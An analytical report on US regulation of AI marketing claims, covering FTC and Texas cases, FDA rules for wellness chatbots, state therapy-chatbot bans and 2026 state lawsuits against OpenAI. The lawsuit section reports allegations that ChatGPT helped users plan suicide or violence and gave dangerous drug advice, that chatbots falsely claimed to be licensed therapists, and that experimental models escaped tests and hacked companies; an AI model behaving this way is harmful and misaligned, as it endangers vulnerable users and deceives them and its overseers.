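IntelliVision may now make claims about accuracy or bias only if reliable tests support them. heise online's *Facial recognition* notes that the settlement did not directly involve a fine. The FTC issued the final order in mid-January 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies to Do What* (2025).

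### Evolv's weapons scanners

Of the four federal cases, the one against Evolv Technologies had the most to do with physical safety. The Massachusetts company sells walk-through scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from harmless objects, and more than 800 schools had them. The FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

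The scanners could not do all of this at the same setting. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly gone through an Evolv scanner. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. In 2023 Evolv introduced a setting meant to catch more knives, but acknowledged that the scanners would still miss some and that schools might need more staff.

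Evolv advertised a test report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi, as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarizes the FTC's allegation that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences.

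An outside test is of little use to buyers if the company can edit the results. NBC 5 Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* compares the 25-page report that Evolv released with a 52-page version that it withheld. The longer version shows that the scanner found most guns but only 58% of knives. It became public only because someone released it by mistake in response to a records request.

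Evolv disagreed with the allegations and told NBC 5 Chicago that the FTC had challenged only its past marketing, not the "core efficacy" of its products. But the marketing for a useful scanner can still be misleading, and a school that expects the scanner to find every weapon may decide that it doesn't need other precautions.

The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the agency's settlement with Evolv, which a judge signed on December 5, 2024. The settlement requires Evolv to have reliable evidence for any future claim about its scanners' performance. Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools did not qualify if they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had later added more. Most of the excluded schools had been able to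 see how the scanners worked before committing further.

The commissioners disagreed about whether the FTC could order even this much. Since *AMG*, the agency cannot use Section 13(b) to get buyers their money back. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, backed the complaint but argued that releasing a school from future payments amounts to a refund. Ferguson replied that the order returned no money and only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had obtained by deception. If Holyoak's view prevails in a later case, the FTC will have little to offer customers locked into a contract.

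Evolv (2025) announced that only five of the 65 eligible customers had cancelled, costing the company about $445,000 a year. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action As Weapons Detection Company*, Cera and Koppelman also found many satisfied customers, although a fund affiliated with their publisher owned Evolv stock. Before relying on the scanners, one school official had police officers walk through them with a range of weapons, which is a better check than relying on advertising.

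However, customer satisfaction is weak evidence about how many weapons the scanners miss. In Dorchester County, Maryland, the scanners raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans over seven months, or an alert on 23% of scans. Staff confirmed 123 weapons, about one for every 270 alerts. Nobody knows how many weapons got through, because the scanners leave no record of the ones they miss.

### The robot lawyer and the hospital summaries

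DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check them. Gizmodo reported that an endorsement attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* came from a website where high school students post their own articles.

A suitable test of DoNotPay's service would have been simple. Lawyers and the service could have drafted the same documents, and other lawyers could have graded them without knowing which was which. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a lawyer without evidence. The ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company settled without admitting or denying the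 allegations.

The Texas case concerned a much more precise claim, a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, advertised this rate for its software, which drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system makes up, such as a diagnosis the patient never had. In September 2024 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement over allegations that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by the figure.

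Texas did not publish a rate of its own, so outsiders can't tell whether Pieces' figure was wrong, or by how much. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries, even if they found no severe hallucinations. At five minutes per summary, comparing them with patients' charts would take 25,000 hours. The result would also depend on what Pieces counted as "severe".

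Pieces paid no penalty. For five years it must either explain what any such figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. This requirement is more useful to buyers than the Workado order, because a hospital can read the definition and ask its doctors whether it makes sense.

### Twelve cases, mostly about money

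Of the five companies, only DoNotPay paid any money, a total of $193,000. The table shows how long the federal cases took. For DoNotPay and Evolv, the period starts with the earliest customers covered by each settlement, so the companies may have made their claims earlier.

| Company | Claims in use by | Final order | Time | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | late 2018 | January 2025 | about 6 years | nothing |
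| DoNotPay | 2021 | January 2025 | 3 to 4 years | $193,000 |
| Evolv | April 2022 | December 2024 | 2 years, 8 months | nothing |
| Workado | October 2023 | August 2025 | 1 year, 10 months | nothing |

The FTC dates Workado's advertisements from November 2022, but some of them mention GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. The table therefore uses the date of the earliest screenshot in the complaint. These cases went faster than the Prevagen case, mainly because the companies settled. Even so, Workado had dropped its 98% claim 14 months before an order prohibited it.

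Most of the FTC's work on AI marketing has been about something else. In September 2024 it announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases. Three were against sellers of online business opportunities who promised that AI would help buyers earn large incomes. The others were against DoNotPay and the writing service Rytr. By August 2025 the FTC had brought six other prominent cases, against Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado, accessiBe, Click Profit and Air AI. Texas's case against Pieces brings the total to twelve, not counting smaller and older cases.

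| Main subject | Cases | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 5 | Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine, Click Profit, Air AI |
| What the product can do | 3 | DoNotPay, accessiBe, Workado |
| Safety or bias | 3 | Evolv, IntelliVision, Pieces |
| What customers might do with the product | 1 | Rytr |

The three companies in the safety row paid nothing, but accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over its claim that an AI tool could make any website accessible to people with disabilities. The earnings cases involve larger nominal sums. Air AI sold software that was supposed to replace human sales staff, and the chance to make money by reselling it. It owed $18 million under its settlement but pays only $50,000, or about 0.3%. The FTC usually suspends the rest of a judgment when a defendant cannot pay it.

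One reason for the emphasis on earnings is legal. The FTC has a rule on business opportunities, and when a seller breaks an FTC rule, the agency can ask a court for refunds despite *AMG*. It has no such rule for claims that an AI product is safe or unbiased. Lost savings are also easier to count than the harm from a biased face scanner.

None of the twelve cases concerned a claim that a general-purpose chatbot is safe or aligned, although a federal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic began in 2026. Regulators mostly chose claims that they could check against test results or show to be untested. They have not tried to evaluate a phrase like "our most aligned model".

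### The Rytr order and the 2026 proposal

Rytr's writing service had a feature that generated customer reviews. Users could type in a few words and get a detailed review with specifics they had never supplied. The FTC said that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and its 2024 order barred Rytr from offering the feature. The vote was 3–2. Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak dissented, objecting that the FTC had not shown that anyone had posted a false review, and that a tool with lawful uses should not be illegal just because customers might misuse it.

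In July 2025 the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. That December the commission set the Rytr order aside, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation of the FTC Act and that the order burdened innovation without benefiting the public. The 2024 majority also had a reasonable argument, since it is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to need thousands of detailed reviews.

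The reversal matters less for safety claims than it may seem to, because the FTC had accused Rytr of helping customers deceive other people, not of exaggerating what its own product could do. Ferguson, who dissented in Rytr, voted for the IntelliVision and Evolv settlements, and the FTC issued the Workado order under his chairmanship. The FTC therefore narrowed its view of when a toolmaker is liable but still required evidence for advertising.

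The policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 is a bigger change. In it, the agency warns against steering a model's outputs to comply with state laws. The statement grew out of a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception. The administration's main example was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination.

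Defenders of the proposal can point out that the ban on deception also covers misleading omissions. If a company changed a chatbot's answers for reasons other than accuracy, many users would want to know, and the company could avoid the problem by telling them. The earlier cases strengthen Fentonmiller's objection that the FTC has not identified a false advertisement or a deceived consumer. The IntelliVision case concerned statements on the company's own website, while the proposal relies on a promise of unaltered accuracy inferred from how companies generally market chatbots.

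The proposal is also in tension with the IntelliVision case, in which the FTC acted against the company for claiming zero bias when its error rates differed between groups. A developer that adjusts a hiring or lending model to even out such differences, as a state law might require, could now be accused of distorting the model's outputs. To avoid both problems, the developer would have to disclose the adjustment and have test results showing how it affected accuracy.

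## Chatbots sold for well-being

A company that wants to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression generally needs the FDA's permission first, because such a chatbot is a medical device. The company can sell the same chatbot to help people "manage stress" without that permission. Supplements are regulated in a similar way, since an herb legally becomes a drug when its seller claims it treats a disease. Wellness chatbots are therefore the AI products that most resemble supplements, and in some respects federal law requires even less of their sellers.

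Researchers from Stanford and two other universities told the FDA that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults had used AI language models for mental health (Stanford HAI, 2025). People can talk to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, characters such as "My Therapist" that run on a general-purpose model, or apps built for mental health such as Ash.

### How a chatbot avoids device review

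The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which says software is not a medical device if its maker intends it for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and its purpose is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the statute protects only software in this way. Other wellness products depend on the FDA's decision not to enforce its rules, a decision the agency could reverse.

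The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on January 6, explains how the agency applies the exemption. The FDA looks first at what the seller claims. An app may promise relaxation, better sleep, higher self-esteem or sharper thinking, but a promise to help treat an anxiety disorder takes it outside the policy. The seller may still name a disease if experts generally accept that healthy habits help with it, but must say that the product "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. One FDA example is an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety". FTC staff consider "may" and "helps" inadequate as qualifiers in health advertising, so wording that satisfies the FDA could cause trouble with the FTC.

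The second test is risk. A product fails if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses a technology that could endanger people without specific controls. The FDA's examples of failures include tanning lamps, lasers, implants and electrical stimulation of the brain. These are all physical hazards, and none of the FDA's examples is a chatbot. A chatbot capable of encouraging self-harm arguably fails the test too, but the FDA doesn't discuss this in the guidance. It does warn there that being covered by the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

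The table compares the two sets of rules.

| | Supplement | Wellness chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claim allowed without approval | "promotes mental well-being" | "helps manage stress" |
| Claim that needs approval | relieves clinical depression | treats an anxiety disorder |
| Legal status after the second claim | unapproved drug | medical device |
| Disclaimer | DSHEA requires one | the guidance asks for none |
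| Reports of serious harm | seller must send them to the FDA | no general federal duty |
| FDA's power over a harmful product | can ban it by proving unreasonable risk | no device powers if the statute exempts it |

The FDA took more than ten years to ban ephedra, but it had the power to do so. It cannot use its medical-device powers against software that the statute excludes from its definition of a device unless it first shows that the software's real purpose is medical.

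A company can change its wording quickly. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025), from the Associated Press, describes Earkick, an app whose chatbot looks like a panda. The company at first avoided the word "therapist", then adopted it after users wrote it in reviews, because it helped people find the app in searches. In September 2025 the company backed away from such terms again. Its website replaced "empathetic AI counselor" with "chatbot for self care", though a user in distress could have had much the same conversation under either description.

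The guidance may also discourage a useful safety feature, suicide risk assessment. In a passage mainly about wearable sensors, the FDA excludes products that tell users to take a specific clinical action. A sensor may suggest that a professional evaluation could help, but may not name a condition. If the FDA applied this passage to chatbots, an app that properly assessed suicide risk could look more like a medical device than one that ignored it.

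### What the FDA's advisers wanted

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers about AI devices for mental health. The chair began by excluding widely available general-purpose tools from the discussion, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). By then the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, but none used generative AI for a mental health condition. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from a company with its own app, reports that authorizations had reached 1,614 by September 2026, still with none for generative AI that treats a mental health condition.

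FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical patient the committee considered. The patient has major depression and refuses therapy, but will try a prescription app that talks like a therapist. Members thought such an app could reach people who would otherwise get no help, but feared it would miss signs of self-harm, invent advice, encourage overuse, or behave differently after an update.

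Members wanted trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list. People on a waiting list get no attention, so almost any friendly conversation might look like an effective treatment by comparison. Members also wanted to know how often an app fails to detect an emergency, and whether patients function better in daily life as well as scoring better on a questionnaire.

The committee was much more worried about apps sold without a prescription. It would consider them only for mild depression that a clinician had already diagnosed. Letting an app make the diagnosis seemed riskier still, because it would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts, which members did not trust current systems to do. *The AI Chatbot Is In* (Lenz, 2025) reports that members were so concerned about children and adolescents that they "did not know what to say".

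A wellness chatbot can reach the same depressed patient without meeting any of these conditions. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research group, told the committee that the distinction between wellness tools and devices is flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Earlier in the meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, had argued that existing FDA rules address the major risks of low-risk wellness tools. He said Ash users repeatedly get reminders that it cannot diagnose them and that they also need professional care. The committee asked for more precise definitions of therapy and wellness. These would help companies but would not resolve Zuckerman's objection, because a user's condition can change without any change to the product's label.

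The FDA's next public step was a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which FDA (2026) announced on August 18. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a proposal to set requirements according to how independently a device acts and how much its output matters clinically. Developers would also put a device through a "competency assessment" loosely modeled on the training of doctors. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the general approach but asks the FDA not to apply it to software that is not legally a device, which would leave the rules for wellness chatbots unchanged.

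### Four comparisons from 24 experts

Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, asked what a responsible well-being chatbot would look like. They first interviewed 18 experts in technology design, ethics and health policy, who agreed on little except that some chatbots resemble nutritional supplements and others resemble over-the-counter drugs. The researchers then read more than 100 laws, regulations, guidance documents and court cases to see how the United States treats comparable products and services. Finally, they presented their tentative findings to six new experts, all with clinical or mental health backgrounds, and to some of the original 18.

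Two questions produce four comparisons. The first is whether the tool's maker guarantees relief to people with a particular condition or only promises to make generally healthy people feel better. The second is whether the maker is more like the distributor of a product or the provider of a service whose quality affects the result.

- A chatbot like an **over-the-counter drug** has passed clinical trials and guarantees a specific benefit.
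- One like a **primary care provider** guarantees effective treatment or, failing that, a referral to someone who can help.
- One like a **supplement** contains a proven technique but does not guarantee that the technique will work when the chatbot delivers it.
- One like a **yoga instructor** guides the user through an activity such as journaling, without answering for the outcome.

The experts saw different main risks in each. The next table shows how much weight they gave seven risks. The supplement and yoga comparisons share a column because their ratings were identical.

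| Risk | Supplement or yoga instructor | Over-the-counter drug | Primary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or mental safety | relevant | top priority | top priority |
| Failure to work | less relevant | top priority | top priority |
| Replacing clinical care | top priority | relevant | less relevant |
| Replacing friends and self-care | top priority | relevant | relevant |
| Giving the public a rosy picture of mental illness | top priority | less relevant | less relevant |
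| Unequal access | relevant | top priority | top priority |
| Distressing comments | important | less relevant | less relevant |

The low rating for "failure to work" in the first column is questionable. Replacing clinical care is dangerous largely because the replacement may not work, so the two risks are hard to separate. Ineffective products also cost people money, as in the Prevagen case.

The experts disagreed about whether a supplement-like chatbot is a responsible product. One health technology researcher saw "nothing wrong" with an ineffective tool unless someone could prove that it had harmed an individual. Others thought that doing little good was enough to disqualify it. They added that if regulators barely look at these tools, and developers judge them mainly by whether users like them, something will eventually go wrong. Everyone had accepted the principle that risks should be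 in proportion to benefits. Supplements satisfy it by offering little of either, but two experts were still not satisfied and began to doubt the principle, though neither could suggest a better one.

The experts also disagreed about tools that help many people and badly harm a few. Most of those with medical or health policy backgrounds would accept such a tool if its maker disclosed the danger. A psychiatric nurse compared it to lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that causes a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. Experts in ethics and design were more reluctant to treat a death as a side effect. The comparison with lamotrigine assumes that someone has measured the risk, but developers of wellness chatbots don't have to produce a risk figure.

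The study has limits as a guide to policy. The researchers recruited many of the experts through their own contacts and interviewed no patients or users. The paper also does not clearly separate two of its comparisons, since it likens an unproven therapy chatbot to a supplement in one place and to a yoga instructor in another.

Cooper and colleagues still recommend that every such tool have an "active ingredient", a method with good evidence behind it, such as cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. They say the FDA already requires this of supplements, which overstates the law. Sellers need evidence for the claims they make, but the FDA does not check before sale that an ingredient is effective. A proven ingredient is also weaker evidence that a chatbot works than that a pill does, because a chatbot may deliver CBT well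 in one conversation and badly in the next, while every capsule contains the same dose.

### Woebot and the price of asking first

Woebot was one of the first therapy chatbots and once operated in more than 120 countries. It used software to interpret what people typed, then followed fixed rules to guide them through cognitive behavioral therapy. This made it more predictable than today's chatbots, which compose each answer afresh. The company sought FDA approval but shut Woebot down before getting it. According to Cooper and colleagues, it did so because the FDA had not worked out how to regulate such a system and because Woebot was losing ground to newer chatbots whose makers had not asked for approval.

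An honest supplement maker faces a similar problem when it pays for tests that its competitors skip. But Woebot is only one company, and nobody knows whether it would have survived if the FDA had moved faster. Its technology was aging, and users might have left anyway. Cooper and colleagues add that most companies seeking approval for other digital mental health products went bankrupt during the process or soon after. They cite only two articles for this, and one is about Akili, a company that was going private.

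The FDA has since tried to lower the cost. MedTech Dive describes a pilot program called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorization while they collect evidence from real patients. One participant, Limbic, provides CBT by telephone with an AI voice. If the program works, it would let a company like Woebot earn money while it gathers evidence. But patients would be using the product before the FDA had decided whether it was safe and effective.

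### The Illinois and Nevada bans

Illinois and Nevada went further than the FDA in 2025 by banning AI products that claim to provide mental health treatment, with fines of up to $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois agency that licenses professionals, said the aim was to leave therapy to licensed therapists. Utah's milder law requires therapy chatbots to protect health information and disclose that they are not human.

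After the Illinois ban, Ash blocked users in the state and asked them to complain to their legislators, while Earkick remained available there, saying that much about the law was unclear. As Shastri notes, many of the new state laws do not cover general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT, which nobody markets as therapy. A person in Illinois who loses access to Ash can therefore send the same messages to ChatGPT.

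The bans may also deter the most careful developers. Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot trained on conversations written by experts, and tested it in a randomized trial of people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Staff monitored every exchange. After eight weeks, participants who used Therabot had fewer symptoms than those who did not. Jacobson called for larger studies, but objected that Illinois offers no way to present evidence that an app is safe and effective. The FDA has such a process, though it is slow. Under the Illinois law, a successful trial gives a company no advantage, and any company can avoid the ban by dropping the word "therapy".

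### Whether buyers take in a disclaimer

Supplement sellers and chatbot companies both rely on disclaimers to keep buyers from expecting medical treatment. The required supplement disclaimer states that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. Chambers (2025), in *150 Years of Detox*, argues that this disclaimer is incomplete because it warns shoppers only about the lack of effectiveness testing, not about safety. With no other warning on the package, a shopper may conclude that a weight-loss tea is at least as safe as ordinary food. Chambers also notes that many people believe the government regulates supplements like drugs. The disclaimer has been on labels for three decades, so if it worked, it would have corrected that belief.

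In 2015, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School and colleagues reviewed studies of the supplement disclaimer and concluded that it does not reliably communicate its intended message. The best study would randomly assign shoppers to see the same bottle with or without the disclaimer, then ask both groups whether the FDA had approved the product. It would also record what they bought, because people can understand a warning and still ignore it.

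The disclaimer may soon become less visible. On December 11, FDA (2025) announced that it would not enforce the every-panel rule for now, and CRN wants a permanent change so that one boxed disclaimer on a single panel is enough if each claim refers to it. NutraIngredients' *FDA considers rulemaking and enforcement discretion on DSHEA disclaimer* (2025) quotes a letter in which the industry argues that a prominent disclaimer linked to the claim does not mislead anyone. Lawsuits and demand letters about placement also gave sellers a legal reason to want the change. Moving the disclaimer will do little harm if few shoppers absorb it now, but the industry's argument depends on shoppers absorbing it.

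Unlike a supplement label, a chatbot can repeat a warning at the moment it matters. Chatbot companies seem to be using this advantage less. In 2025 Sonali Sharma and colleagues reported that disclaimers had fallen from 26% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 to about 1%. The figures don't measure whether users heeded the warnings.

Several speakers at the FDA's meeting doubted that people would heed such warnings. A representative of the American Psychiatric Association said that users often ignore frequent alerts, and a committee member argued that reminders cannot overcome people's tendency to trust a machine. Zuckerman thought that patients who avoid therapy were unlikely to follow a message telling them to get it. One of the experts whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed made the same point about nutrition labels, saying that people eat Oreos with the label in front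 of them. These are the opinions of experienced people, and a company could test them by randomly varying its warnings and counting how many distressed users contact a professional.

A chatbot can also contradict its own disclaimer. Two researchers told the committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists, and Stanford HAI mentions one that called itself "flesh-and-blood". A notice at the top of the screen is unlikely to outweigh such claims, especially an hour into a conversation. Under the reasoning in the FTC's acne-app example, a disclaimer that contradicts the product's main message is ineffective.

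### Judging a chatbot by its label or its use

Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* argues against regulating wellness chatbots as medical devices. They offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises, do not claim to treat anyone, and are available at night to people who cannot find or afford a therapist. Device rules would make them more expensive, starting with a registration fee of $11,423 a year. The article accepts those rules for apps such as Rejoyn, whose maker sells it as a treatment for depression.

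The argument is strongest on access, because the alternative to a chatbot is often no help at all. The evidence of benefit is weaker. Reason cites Therabot's 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, but Therabot's developers designed it to treat people with diagnosed conditions, which the article says wellness chatbots don't do. Reason also cites a ten-week study by the makers of Ash, in which 72% of users reported less loneliness. The article mentions no comparison group, and some lonely people feel better after ten weeks without an app. The registration fee is small for most companies with investors, so the main expense is the trials and the waiting.

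Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that the FDA should look at how people use a chatbot. The research group finds that people regularly use language models as mental health tools, whatever the developers call them, and that many developers choose words like "wellness" and "companionship" to avoid regulation. The group says the wellness label no longer matches the risk if a chatbot acts like a therapist.

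This is right about the risk, but a rule based only on use would be hard to apply. People discuss their troubles with every general-purpose chatbot, so the FDA might have to review all of them, along with each update. As a compromise, Stanford HAI proposes requiring developers to offer a separate version designated for therapeutic use, with stricter safety requirements. That would give regulators a specific product to examine. But some users would stay with the ordinary version because they prefer it or because they didn't expect the conversation to turn to suicide.

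Some people tell chatbots directly that they are suicidal, which gives developers information that a company selling St. John's wort does not have about its customers. Cooper and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. The company already scans for such messages and directs users to crisis lines. Lawmakers could require developers to act when a user talks about suicide, regardless of how the product is labeled. Clinicians in the study wanted a proper risk assessment and a guaranteed referral, and called them "non-negotiable".

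Chatbots that screen for suicidal thoughts can raise mostly false alarms, because few users express such thoughts. Suppose that 2 users in 1,000 do so in a given week, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would find 1,900 people at risk and miss 100. It would also wrongly flag 9,980 people, so only about one alert in six would be correct. That is accurate enough for showing a helpline number or asking a follow-up question, but far too unreliable for calling the police.

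## The lawsuits over ChatGPT's safety and the federal investigation

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Eight more states sued on October 14, followed by Texas on October 23 and California on November 16. Regulators' earlier AI cases mostly concerned claims they could check against test results, such as Workado's claim of 98% accuracy. These suits challenge a much broader claim, that a general-purpose chatbot is safe, and courts will have to decide what a company must know before making it. None of the cases has reached trial, so their accounts of harm are still allegations.

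Families had gone to court first. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly helped him plan his death. The widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT answered the gunman's questions about weapons and crowds. Sam Nelson's parents say he died after ChatGPT told him he could safely combine Xanax with kratom, the plant in the FDA's first recall order. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman's claim that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous. The states rely heavily on private suits like these.

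### What OpenAI allegedly promised

Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's web page on parental controls, which carries the slogan "Built with safety in mind", according to News From The States. The complaint's first numbered allegation is "Not so." Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* adds that OpenAI claims to work with experts and regularly update its systems to reduce risks.

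Florida also cites OpenAI's other marketing. On LinkedIn, the company told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". Its advertisements showed people using ChatGPT to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and several posts promoted it for managing health care. Chief executive Sam Altman called the GPT-5 model a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state objects that the advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

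The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten legal claims in the suit. Four allege deceptive or unfair trade practices, two allege negligence, two allege product liability, one alleges fraudulent misrepresentation, and one alleges public nuisance. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

The eight states that sued in October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They relied mainly on their consumer protection laws. Nebraska also used its law on designing online services for children, according to *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026). *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026), a commentary hostile to OpenAI, summarizes Arizona's complaint, which the other states largely repeated. The table pairs claims that Arizona calls deceptive with facts from the complaints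 filed by Arizona, Florida or the other states.

| What OpenAI allegedly claimed | What the states cite against it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | Researchers posing as teenagers got plans for drug use, extreme diets and self-injury |
| It limits "risky or unsafe requests" | Conversations before suicides and shootings |
| It offers reliable medical advice | A study in which people using AI diagnosed illnesses no better than people without it |
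| It does complicated tasks "without the need for human oversight" | Courts fined lawyers who filed cases that ChatGPT had invented |
| It encourages "critical thinking skills" | Studies linking reliance on ChatGPT to weaker recall and reasoning |
| OpenAI puts safety first | Its experimental models escaped from tests and hacked other companies |

Some of these phrases may be Arizona's wording rather than OpenAI's, and a company is more likely to have evidence for its own words than for a state's summary of them.

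The states chose to sue separately. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Nebraska's attorney general wants parents from the state on the jury. Kansas's attorney general called it "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members have introduced more than 150 AI bills, most of which have not received even a committee vote. Separate suits give the states more chances to win, but courts could reach different conclusions about the same advertisement.

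### How well the evidence fits the claims

Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, posed as teenagers and typically got a brief warning followed by a detailed, personalized plan. Their test is among the most relevant evidence because it examined ChatGPT itself and the kind of user the advertisements mention. But they chose their questions to look for failures, so the results don't show how often an ordinary teenager would encounter one.

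The medical study was a randomized experiment, which makes it stronger than most of the other research in Florida's complaint. It found that AI gave people no advantage in diagnosing themselves. This undercuts an advertisement that promises better health decisions, but it does not show that people who consult ChatGPT end up worse off than people who don't.

Much of the other research covers chatbots in general. Psychiatrist Andrew Clark found that, 90% of the time, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. ChatGPT was among the chatbots tested, but the complaint doesn't give its individual score. In another example, a chatbot the complaint doesn't name approved of a trip to the woods by a girl who had mentioned hearing voices. OpenAI can object to this evidence, just as a supplement maker would object if a regulator cited tests of a competitor's pills.

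Florida cites two other findings that are easy to misread. In a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio means little unless we know how often "yes" was the right answer. In a four-week study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, but lonely people may have used it more.

### Testing two of the statements

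"Built with safety in mind" describes an intention. It would be literally false only if OpenAI had given safety no thought, and nobody could say how much thought would be enough, so a judge could easily treat it as puffery. OpenAI's statement that it works with experts is more specific, but the company could probably prove it with contracts and meeting notes. Florida's reply, "Not so," is therefore a weak rebuttal to the literal wording of these claims.

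Florida would do better to argue that the page leads parents to believe the controls work. The state's deceptive practices law tells courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, and the FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression. If the page gives that impression, OpenAI should have tested the controls before promoting them. It would need to know how many families link their accounts, how often an alert reaches a parent when a child is in danger, and how often the system sends false alarms. Florida alleges that linking is voluntary and that OpenAI alerts parents only in "limited situations".

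"Safe by default" is easier to test because "by default" implies that protections apply without anyone switching them on. An investigator could open accounts as a 14-year-old and see which rules apply. Florida alleges that the free version had no age check. If that is true, the statement was false for every teenager the system treated as an adult. OpenAI might reply that it protects the users it identifies as minors. But then, before posting the claim, it should have measured how many minors its method misses.

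A claim that a chatbot is "safe" also needs a figure for how often it gives dangerous replies. Suppose OpenAI had tested 3,000 conversations about self-harm and found no dangerous replies. The true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people of all ages talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week. If each has one such conversation, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 dangerous conversations a week.

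A company might consider that acceptable for a product that helps many more people. Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it, and Iowa's attorney general quoted the remark when announcing the suit. That position is reasonable to argue for, but a parent who reads only "safe by default" would not know that OpenAI's chief executive holds it. Adding "helps", as the LinkedIn post does, does not qualify the claim enough to meet the FTC staff's standard for health advertising.

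### OpenAI's reply and its likely defenses

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections. The company also wants rules for the whole industry (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and older, and that anyone under 18 needs permission from a parent or guardian. Nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it.

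That average could hide some very heavy use. If 99 teenagers use ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and one uses it for eight hours, the average is still under 15 minutes. The states are mostly concerned about teenagers like the last one, so OpenAI would also need to publish how many very heavy users it has.

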